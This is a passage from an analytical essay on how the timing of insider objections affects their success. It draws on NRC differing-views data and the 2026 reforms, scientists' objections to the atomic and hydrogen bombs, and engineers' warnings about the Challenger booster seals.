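Objecting may harm the objector, whether or not the objection succeeds. In the 2013 survey, according to Government Executive, 75% of participants who had used the non-concurrence process said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed promotions, and 25% reported verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues.

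Those percentages may describe only part of the group. They match six, five, two and two people out of eight, but the 32% who felt fully considered cannot come from a group of eight. The detailed questions may have been answered only by people who had already reported some bad consequence. If so, the share of all users with poor reviews would be lower than 75%.

The NRC has some evidence about reprisals beyond what objectors believe. Its inspector general confirmed in 2010 that several employees had received lower ratings immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the objection was the cause. An internal study of reprisals, partly redacted in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found about five reports of reprisal in three years. Its writers thought that fear might keep other employees from reporting, and they warned against drawing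 general conclusions from the surveys of objectors because so few people had used either process.

Users of the late channel reported bad consequences too. The agency withheld the details to protect their anonymity, but Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published an uncensored page obtained from confidential sources. The percentages on it suggest that nine people replied in 2013, probably the same nine whose satisfaction the agency had publicized. In a second survey in 2016, all respondents said they had suffered a negative consequence, but every answer was either 0% or 100%, and Lochbaum acknowledged that there may have been only one respondent. When the NRC refused his appeal for the official release of the data, it confirmed that the pool of users was "very small".

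Objecting does not always damage a career. Six of the nine people who used the late channel had received an award. After Senator Edward Markey cited the 2013 survey at a hearing, an agency spokesman pointed to the head of the risk analysis division. He had filed a non-concurrence against a January staff paper on extending the lives of old reactors, and he still had his job. But he was a senior manager, and the example does not show whether his objection changed the paper.

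Many more employees fear retaliation than file formal objections. In a 2015 survey of all NRC staff, cited in the reprisal study, about 62% said they would be willing to use the formal processes and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of employees thought the processes harmed careers, and about half didn't know. In interviews, Harrison also heard that people didn't file because they expected it to achieve nothing.

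Early objectors at the agency are also easier to identify. Non-concurrence is open mainly to people who worked on a document and offers no anonymity, so colleagues will know who objected. Someone who waits until the agency has issued the document can file without giving a name. An employee who expects to suffer for objecting therefore has a reason to wait, even if an earlier objection would be more likely to change the decision.

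### Faster reviews since 2026

In Harrison's project, the people who filed cases worried mainly about whether the process led to good decisions, while the managers who decided them worried mainly about the time and staff it took. Harrison called this difference the project's biggest challenge. His recommendations included letting managers use smaller panels, or no panel when an objection repeated an earlier one without new information.

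The agency has since come under more pressure to move quickly. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress told it to ensure that differing opinions affected decisions and schedules only in proportion to their importance for safety, and a presidential order demanded wider reforms. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (October 2025) recommended quicker handling of differing professional opinions and ways to resolve them without escalation.

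The agency announced new rules in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences had historically taken 59 working days and that the agency now aims for 11 to 15. For differing professional opinions, the agency cut its target from 135 working days, which it had not always met, to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each case by its importance for safety, and those assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials with non-concurrences, the process averaged 7.5 working days.

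Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that the reviews would be just as thorough and that many past objections had not been very important for safety. He said there were about ten cases a year or fewer. A shorter review could help early objectors, because a manager has less reason to resist a delay of two weeks than one of nearly three months. But it could hurt objectors whose evidence takes time to gather or explain, especially if the initial ranking underestimates the danger.

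The reform may also make the first objection more important. The agency now checks whether it has already dealt with an issue and, if so, will not spend new resources on it. The 2020 directive had let employees raise a failed non-concurrence again as a differing professional opinion. If managers treat the second filing as a repeat, an employee who objects early with weak evidence may find it harder to get another full review later, unless they bring something new.

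## Scientists against the atomic bomb in 1945 and the hydrogen bomb in 1949

Unlike employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the scientists who built the first atomic bombs had no forms or deadlines for objecting, and almost none of them objected until the bombs were nearly ready. In 1949 the US government consulted its scientific advisers before deciding whether to urgently develop the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, and they advised against it. If timing mattered most, the advisers of 1949 should have been far more successful than the objectors of 1945.

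### A project that nobody opposed at the start

President Franklin Roosevelt decided in 1941 to try to build an atomic bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described this in The New York Review of Books in 1982 as a lonely decision, driven by a fear of German work that turned out to be unfounded. In 1943 the army began building huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State to make the explosive material. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, mostly for those plants. The government had spent most of that money before any of the scientists asked it to hold back the bomb.

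*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debates, reports that virtually none of them challenged the atomic bomb's development before Germany's defeat. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, later testified that he did not think anybody had opposed making it. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. The lack of objections in 1941 and 1942 makes it harder to test whether objecting before an organization commits works better.

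In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat already doubted that his work was justified, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut to a bomb, according to *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave.

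The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier that accused Rotblat of spying. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he told people he was going because he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Rotblat asked to leave but did not ask for the project to stop, so his departure was not an insider objection in the sense used here. He also could not explain why he was leaving, so his departure could hardly have persuaded anyone else. His description of the colleagues who stayed is more relevant to timing. Some wanted to find out whether the theory worked, and thought that the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others put the debate off until the end of the war with Japan,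 because they thought the bomb might save American lives. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let someone else decide.

Two senior officials raised a related issue before the bomb was finished. On 30 September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research, and his deputy James Conant sent the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, memoranda on the international handling of atomic bombs. They feared an arms race and wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union before the war ended. According to Galison and Bernstein, Roosevelt and Stimson kept the bomb secret anyway. Bush and Conant failed even though they had access to the top of government, wrote more than nine months before the first test and asked only for a change in diplomacy.

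### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, recommended that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the project's Chicago laboratory. A group there led by James Franck then set up a committee to study the question, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Its seven members finished their report on 11 June, ten days after the recommendation they were objecting to.

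Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, asked the government to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not ask it to stop making bombs, and they allowed for a later attack on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust that the United States needed for an international agreement to control nuclear weapons.

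For readers who thought such an agreement was hopeless, they argued that the United States should still delay revealing the bomb. Without an agreement, an arms race would begin as soon as other countries knew that the bomb worked. Within five or six years, the United States could have a substantial stockpile, while its rivals would have been relying on guesses.

The committee's seven scientists also expected people to say that Congress and the public would "require a return for their money", which is the reasoning behind the sunk-cost effect. They replied that the country had made large stocks of poison gas without using them, and that polls showed the public approved of this decision. They added that the plants and materials could serve peaceful purposes such as producing power. Their reply is evidence that people close to the project thought officials were likely to reason this way, but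 not that any official did.

Copies of the Franck Report reached Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, the four physicists who advised the Interim Committee. On 16 June they reported that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Stimson may not have wanted scientists' advice on this. Gordon Arneson, who took the Interim Committee's minutes, told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Stimson regarded the bomb's use as a matter for himself and General George Marshall to take directly to the President. Officials were so angry about the Franck Report that they inked out sentences in every copy. On the scale used here, its outcome was "recorded only".

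Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Harry Truman with a petition. In early July he sent colleagues at other project sites a first version, which asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs for the current phase of the war. According to the notes to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at Chicago signed it, but he rewrote it to broaden support instead of submitting it.

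The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked for much less. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its detailed peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed this weaker request, only 11 more people than had signed the earlier version. It was dated 17 July, a day after the first successful test in New Mexico and 20 days before the attack on Hiroshima.

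Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Groves did not send it to Stimson until August. An assistant filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The outcome therefore counts as "ignored", though Groves had read enough of the petition to want to keep it from the President.

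Officials later listed the signers of Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and, for many of them, noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text with these details, infers that the lists were meant for retaliation.

### Four years of slow work on the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a second reaction, in which light atoms fuse. Scientists called the idea "the Super". They expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and they saw no upper limit to its power, because adding cheap fuel would make the explosion larger. Physicists had discussed it since 1942, but Los Alamos gave it a low priority during the war.

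The four physicists who had found no alternative to using the atomic bomb were also the first to advise against the hydrogen bomb. They had recommended developing it in June 1945, but reversed themselves in September, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster that using it would cause.

Los Alamos still kept a small group researching the hydrogen bomb. In February 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian body in charge of the nuclear programme, decided to take the next steps, partly because Fermi had changed his mind again. But the work remained slow, and Edward Teller, its most persistent supporter, had left for Chicago, frustrated by the pace.

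For four years the government came fairly close to following the physicists' advice of 1945, but the advice probably had little to do with this. Galison and Bernstein point out that nobody knew how to build the Super, that one of its likely ingredients was extremely difficult to produce, and that the military had not asked for it. Some of the objectors had also lost their conviction. By 1947 or 1948 Compton was so worried about the Soviet Union that he wanted the United States to have the Super first.

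### The advice of October 1949

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic weapons. The commission referred the question to its General Advisory Committee at Strauss's request. Oppenheimer chaired the nine-member committee, which included Conant and Fermi, and the commission had almost always followed its scientific advice.

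Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. None would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and all agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. The committee thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But only a full test could show whether a design worked, and the project might need many tests.

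The members also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and a study of a large expansion in the production of nuclear explosives. Part of their case against the Super was that the country could already retaliate with its existing atomic weapons if the Soviet Union ever used one.

The committee members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex arguing that it could become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. They hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a Soviet test from a distance if the Soviet Union broke the pledge.

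Oppenheimer had trouble defending the wording of the majority annex at his 1954 security hearing. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that the annex opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort, but he said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. A reader in 1949 could reasonably have taken the annex as a demand to give up the weapon for good.

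The 1949 objection to the hydrogen bomb was early by most measures. The government had spent little on the bomb, had no working design and had not promised it to anyone. The advice also came from eminent people whose job was to give it.

### Why Truman overruled it

The commissioners disagreed about this advice. Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views in November in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed going ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling such weapons, then develop the Super if that failed and the military agreed.

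Smyth wrote that a decision against the Super would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, an argument that applies to many early objections. Dean thought that announcing that the United States would not develop the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. The commissioners all accepted that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably build a bomb about as quickly as Americans could.

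Supporters of the Super lobbied more effectively than its opponents over the next two months. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word brief and hinted that Congress would react angrily if he refused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent a paper stating that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. The General Advisory Committee kept its report secret as instructed. Rabi later regretted that the committee had left the lobbying to the other side.

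Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant, and could not see why the Soviet Union would hold back just because the United States did. Bundy judged that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to hope it would. By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position made sense. The story was starting to reach the newspapers, and Truman wanted to act before public debate forced him to.

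The draft recommendation to Truman had a paragraph deferring the decision on developing the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, but Acheson took it out to satisfy Johnson. The paragraph would have committed the government first to finding out whether the Super was possible and given it a set occasion to reconsider. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Progress Report* (1952) quotes Truman's directive of 31 January as an order "to determine the technical feasibility" of the weapon, but Acheson had already recognized that the government would probably build it as soon as scientists showed that it could work. In March a secret order called for an all-out effort.

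The final meeting on the hydrogen bomb took seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, everyone nodded, and Truman replied, "We have no choice. We'll go ahead."

This account makes rivalry the deciding reason, and the wider setting supports it. The Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin the year before, the Communists had just won the civil war in China, and Truman had more critics on the right than on the left. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union four days before Truman's decision, but too late to influence it.

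By early 1951 physicists had found a much more promising design, which also weakened the objectors' technical case. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he could not imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known of that design in 1949. Early objectors often have to rely on unsolved technical problems, and a single good idea can remove that part of their case. The moral argument against the weapon did not depend on the design, but it had persuaded neither Acheson nor Truman.

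### Requests to postpone the first test

In 1952 the United States was preparing to explode its first full-scale hydrogen device, code-named Mike, on a Pacific atoll. Bush was serving with Oppenheimer on a panel that advised the State Department on disarmament. Early that year he became convinced that a successful test would end the last chance to prevent the development of these weapons, because a ban on testing could work only before either the United States or the Soviet Union had one. He privately pressed Acheson to delay the test.

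Bush and Oppenheimer also worried about what the Soviet Union could learn from the fallout. Research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) suggests that they were right, because the debris may well have revealed the central idea of the American design, that the fuel must be strongly compressed. British scientists learned this from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. If Soviet scientists learned it from the American debris, then the test that the government held for fear of falling behind helped the Soviet Union catch up.

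Acheson would not try to change the plan. Bundy thought Acheson was almost surely right to see it as impossible to stop by then, given its technical success and political support, and no one ever asked Truman to delay the test for Bush's reason. But Truman had not yet approved the test series. He approved it on 10 September, according to *Approval for Operation IVY* (Anamosa, 1952). As with the Dutch railways, the formal decision came months after the people involved had come to think they could no longer stop.

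On 9 September 1952, the day before Truman's approval, another physicist, Hans Bethe, asked for far less in a letter to Dean, now chairman of the commission. Bethe had refused in February 1950 to work on the Super, calling it morally wrong. He later joined the work, at first hoping to prove the weapon impossible, and came to regard it as inevitable. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, reproduces parts of the letter. The test was due on 1 November, three days before the presidential election. Bethe feared that politicians would use it in the campaign, that voters would think the country invincible, and that Europeans would be frightened.

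He wanted the commission to wait until 15 November, or at least until the day after the election. He wrote that a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the weapons programme. Truman rejected waiting for the election because he thought it would let politics influence a matter of national security. The test took place on 1 November.

Late objectors sometimes succeed because they ask for only a short delay. Bethe failed even though he was an expert on the programme and his request would have barely affected it. However, his reason was political, and he might have done better with a technical one. Officials were also still concerned about the Soviet Union. In a 1952 memorandum in U.S. State Department records, one official wrote that it would be "disastrous" if the Soviet Union built up a stock of about a hundred such weapons first.

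### Timing or rivalry

The table sets each objection against what the government had already committed.

| Date | Objectors | Commitments by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Money and plants for the atomic bomb | Recorded only |
| June 1945 | Franck's committee | Official advice to use the bomb without warning | Recorded only |
| July 1945 | Szilard and 69 others | A successful test | Ignored |
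| September 1945 | Four scientific advisers | A little research on the Super | Slow research continued |
| October 1949 | General Advisory Committee | More research, but no urgent programme | Recorded only |
| Early 1952 | Bush | Two years of urgent work and a planned test | Recorded only |
| September 1952 | Bethe | A test date less than eight weeks away | Recorded only |

The objections of June and July 1945 are weak evidence that objecting early works better. They came late and failed, which fits the claim, but the country was at war, the signers could not appeal to the public or even talk freely to each other, and Groves was able to hold back the petition himself. Nobody had objected to building the bomb in 1941, so there is no early attempt to compare them with.

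The advice of 1949 is harder to square with the claim that early objections work better, because it failed even though the advisers had almost every advantage that Franck and Szilard lacked: peacetime, formal standing, a request for their opinion and a programme that barely existed. They did get further than Szilard, whose petition ended in an assistant's file. They won over three of the five commissioners, and the President received their recommendation. But this may owe more to their position than to their timing. A single failure can't refute a claim about how often early objections succeed, though it does show that objecting early and having expert standing are not enough.

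Rivalry can explain the failure because it creates a penalty for cancelling before the organization has spent anything. In the earlier worked example, a cancellation penalty above 20 made it better to finish the project even from the first day. For Truman, the penalty was the prospect of facing a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one. Once he believed this could happen, it hardly mattered that the government had spent so little on the Super. The Super's history supports this reading. The government was content with slow research while it thought it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, and it ordered an urgent programme about six months after the Soviet test.

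Truman may have overestimated the danger of waiting. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, compared the later American and Soviet tests. He concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to catch up, and its far larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected it meanwhile. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee's advice basically correct. Bundy found York's argument persuasive technically but not politically, because any president would have been blamed heavily if he had stayed out of the race and the Soviet Union had then appeared to win it.

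The atomic bomb project partly tests the same idea, because the feared rival disappeared. If rivalry alone had kept the project going, it should have slowed when Germany abandoned its bomb, or at the latest when Germany surrendered in May 1945, but it did not slow at either point. By the surrender, the plants were running and the bomb was weeks from its test, so commitment is a plausible reason the work continued. However, the United States was still fighting Japan, and if Rotblat remembered Groves's remark correctly, at least one person in charge already saw the Soviet Union as the rival.

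On the General Advisory Committee, only Fermi and Rabi proposed a joint pledge with the Soviet Union not to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer and the majority asked Truman to hold back whatever the Soviet Union did, and his question about the Russians was enough to defeat them. A joint pledge, with tests that could be detected, would at least have given him another answer. It would also have allowed theoretical research to continue, so the United States would have lost less time if the pledge had failed. This matters to anyone who objects to a project that has competitors, including staff at rival AI developers. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the pledge idea, and no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Bundy thought it was the great missed opportunity of the period, but he did not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

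## The space shuttle's booster seals, 1977 to 1986

The scientists of 1945 and 1949 objected to different weapons, so the weapons may explain why the outcomes differed. Engineers on the US space shuttle, by contrast, raised much the same concern about a single joint in the booster rockets for more than eight years, from well before the first flight until the night before the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, designed and built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The fullest account is the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), which includes testimony from most of the people involved.

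### How the joint worked

Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with solid fuel. At the launch site, workers lowered a tongue on the rim of one segment into a groove on the rim of the next. Two rubber rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the booster to seal the gap between tongue and groove, and putty on the inside kept burning gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outwards, compressing the air behind it and forcing the primary ring into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup.

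But the same pressure bent the tongue and groove apart, so the gap kept widening for about 0.6 seconds. A ring had to seal before the gap opened too far, or spring back fast enough to follow the metal, and rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In 1985, Thiokol engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a real joint opened. At 100°F (38°C) the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real motor, gas pressure could help push the ring into place, but only if the gas reached the ring in time.

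### Warnings before the first flight

In November 1973, NASA awarded Thiokol a contract worth an estimated $800 million, mainly because its bid was the cheapest. The first sign of trouble came in 1977, when the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches in a test with pressurized water. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. The company's engineers did not think the result proved there was a serious problem.

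Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In October 1977 he wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and that the best long-term solution was to redesign the tongue. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, the chief engineer for the boosters' motors. In the first, from January 1978, Ray called for shims, thin pieces of metal that tighten the joint, to prevent leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, from January 1979, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and warned that the secondary ring could lose contact altogether.

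The Rogers Commission found no reply from Eudy, and Thiokol apparently never received the memos. The deaf effect does not fully explain this, because Eudy himself had written in September 1977 that he would prefer to correct the design. NASA did not redesign the joint, but by 1980 it had adopted thicker shims and larger rings. The records don't show whether the memos were the reason for those changes.

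In May 1980 a committee NASA had set up to check whether the shuttle was fit to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including motor firings with the fuel at 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough. The committee accepted the motor's certification in September, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981.

These warnings came well before the first flight, but late relative to the contract. Eudy's note suggests that Thiokol had finished machining some of the steel cases by September 1977. Thiokol also disputed Marshall's measurements of the gap, and the two sides had not settled the argument when Challenger was lost.

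### How damage became acceptable

The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and managers did not mention this at the top-level review before the next flight. After another flight damaged rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing, which left a safety margin of about 5%, so NASA judged some damage acceptable and approved the next flight.

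In December 1982, Marshall formally recognized that it could not rely on the secondary ring, so the failure of the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, NASA waived its requirement for a backup, but many managers still assumed that the secondary ring would usually work.

In April 1985 a primary ring in a booster's nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The secondary ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", which required managers, before each launch, to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He waived the constraint for the next six flights. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the problem as closed. Thiokol had proposed this after Marshall asked it to clear old problems from the list. Because of that entry, the constraint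 did not come up in the review for Challenger. Mulloy later called the entry a mistake.

### A memo and a briefing in 1985

By the summer of 1985 the shuttle was the country's main launch vehicle. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA aimed to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 and had promised launches to satellite owners, but it was struggling to manage nine flights in 1985.

On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that if what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether that joint held, and people could die. He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem but did not ask NASA to stop flying.

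On 20 August, Lund announced the task force Boisjoly had asked for, but by October another member, Robert Ebeling, was opening a report with the word "HELP!" and complaining of constant delays. Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He said so to others on the task force but, he later testified, "not to the right people".

The day before Lund's announcement, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. They described every known case of damage, called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" and urged faster work on a solution. They also advised that it was safe to keep flying if workers checked each joint for leaks with air at 200 pounds per square inch. This check could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. The share of flights with problems in the joints between segments was 14% when workers used 50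 pounds and 56% when they used 200. Marshall accepted the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring.

The Commission concluded that the history presented at this briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The shuttle flew five more times before Challenger's last launch. The briefing's recommendations included more cold tests but no minimum launch temperature, although Thiokol had sent Marshall the results of its rubber tests ten days earlier.

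### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 NASA postponed that day's launch to 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the new launch time. In a conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol staff suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. When the call resumed at 8:45 with more people, Lund recommended not launching until the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

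Thiokol's main evidence came from that earlier cold flight, in January 1985, when gas had blown past primary rings and left jet-black soot. Boisjoly had inspected the parts, and he recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that this memory drove him to fight the launch. But a flight at 75°F had also left soot, and when others on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he could not.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend launching. If Thiokol had kept to that position, the objection would probably have succeeded.

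Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. When Kilminster announced this at about 11 p.m., a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Marshall's managers did not report Thiokol's objection to the higher officials who would make the final decision.

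The shuttle launched at 11:38 the next morning. The air was 36°F (2°C), and the Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the joint that failed was about 28°F (−2°C).

The engineers had a stronger case than they realized. The people on the call had compared temperatures only among flights with damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

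### Pressure to launch or gradual acceptance

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also described "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate" in its recommendations, quoted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*. The evening before the launch, Mulloy had asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He later explained that he was objecting to a new launch rule proposed so late, after 24 flights without one. Mason testified that Marshall's comments made little difference to him.

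Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening, he said, its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. When the evidence is incomplete, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five of Challenger's six joints between segments did not fail.

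Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that launching was safe, but NASA's managers did not take this as an objection. To the Commission, NASA appeared to be asking Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe rather than that it was safe. The Commission also found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident.

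The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called it the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarizes her argument that this happened in small steps. Each time a damaged ring still sealed its joint, engineers and managers had a new reason to consider that much damage safe. Feynman similarly compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because a safe return seemed to show that the risk was low. On Vaughan's account, the people involved no longer saw the damage as dangerous, so nobody had to ignore a known danger.

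The two explanations imply different best times to object. If pressure to launch is the main obstacle, an objection should be least likely to succeed just before a launch and more likely to when the date is far off. If gradual acceptance is the main obstacle, objections should become less likely to succeed with each safe flight, even when nobody is in a hurry. The best time to object would then be after the first unexpected result, or after a new kind of failure that earlier reassurances don't cover. The nozzle failure of 1985 led Mulloy to impose a constraint, but he was soon waiving it routinely.

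The reversal on the last night fits the pressure explanation, but the August briefing fits Vaughan's better, because managers who had the full history and no countdown under way still advised flying. The evidence does not clearly distinguish the two explanations, since the next launch was only eight days after the briefing and Vaughan counted production pressure among the causes of normalization.

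Neither explanation fits the 1970s well. Ray asked for a redesign more than three years before the first flight, when no launch was imminent and there was no record of safe flights. Thiokol's dismissal of the 1977 test could be the first step in Vaughan's process, and the low-cost contract could be an early source of pressure. A simpler possibility is that a redesign was expensive and the two sides disagreed about whether the joint needed one.

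### Asking for a delay or a redesign

The engineers' requests differed greatly in what they would have cost.

| When | Request | Cost of agreeing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–79 | Redesign the joint | New or reworked steel cases | Thicker shims and larger rings, but no redesign |
| May 1980 | Test the joint at full scale | More tests before the first flight | Recorded only |
| July 1985 | Set up a dedicated team | Staff time | Team set up but poorly supported |
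| 27 January 1986, 5:45 p.m. | Wait until noon or the afternoon | A few hours | Replaced by the request below |
| 27 January 1986, 8:45 p.m. | Wait until the rings reach 53°F | A longer delay, and perhaps limits on other winter launches | Thiokol withdrew it |

A short delay is much easier to grant than a redesign, and NASA had postponed the launch for wind that same day. Thiokol's request for a delay still failed, as did Bethe's request to postpone the hydrogen bomb test, perhaps partly because Mulloy saw the 53°F limit as a rule for future launches too, which made a request to delay one launch look much larger.

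A small request can also fail to solve the problem. The launch slipped by two hours for other reasons, to 22 minutes before noon, and the joint was still far below 53°F. Even waiting until the joint was warm enough would have left the fault in place for the next flight. A redesign would have fixed it, but by August 1985 Thompson had warned that several of the promising long-term solutions would take years. He recommended thicker shims and larger rings in the meantime. NASA changed the design only after the accident and was still preparing to resume flights a year after the Commission reported.

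A minimum launch temperature would have cost less than a redesign and protected more than one flight. Thiokol had grounds to propose one from early 1985, when it told Marshall that cold had made gas leaks more likely. If the launch rules had already included a limit, NASA's managers would have had to justify breaking it. Instead, Thiokol had to argue for a new rule overnight. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the concern. But NASA could have set such a limit and then waived it, as Mulloy's six waivers show.

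## Boeing's 737 MAX, 2011 to 2018

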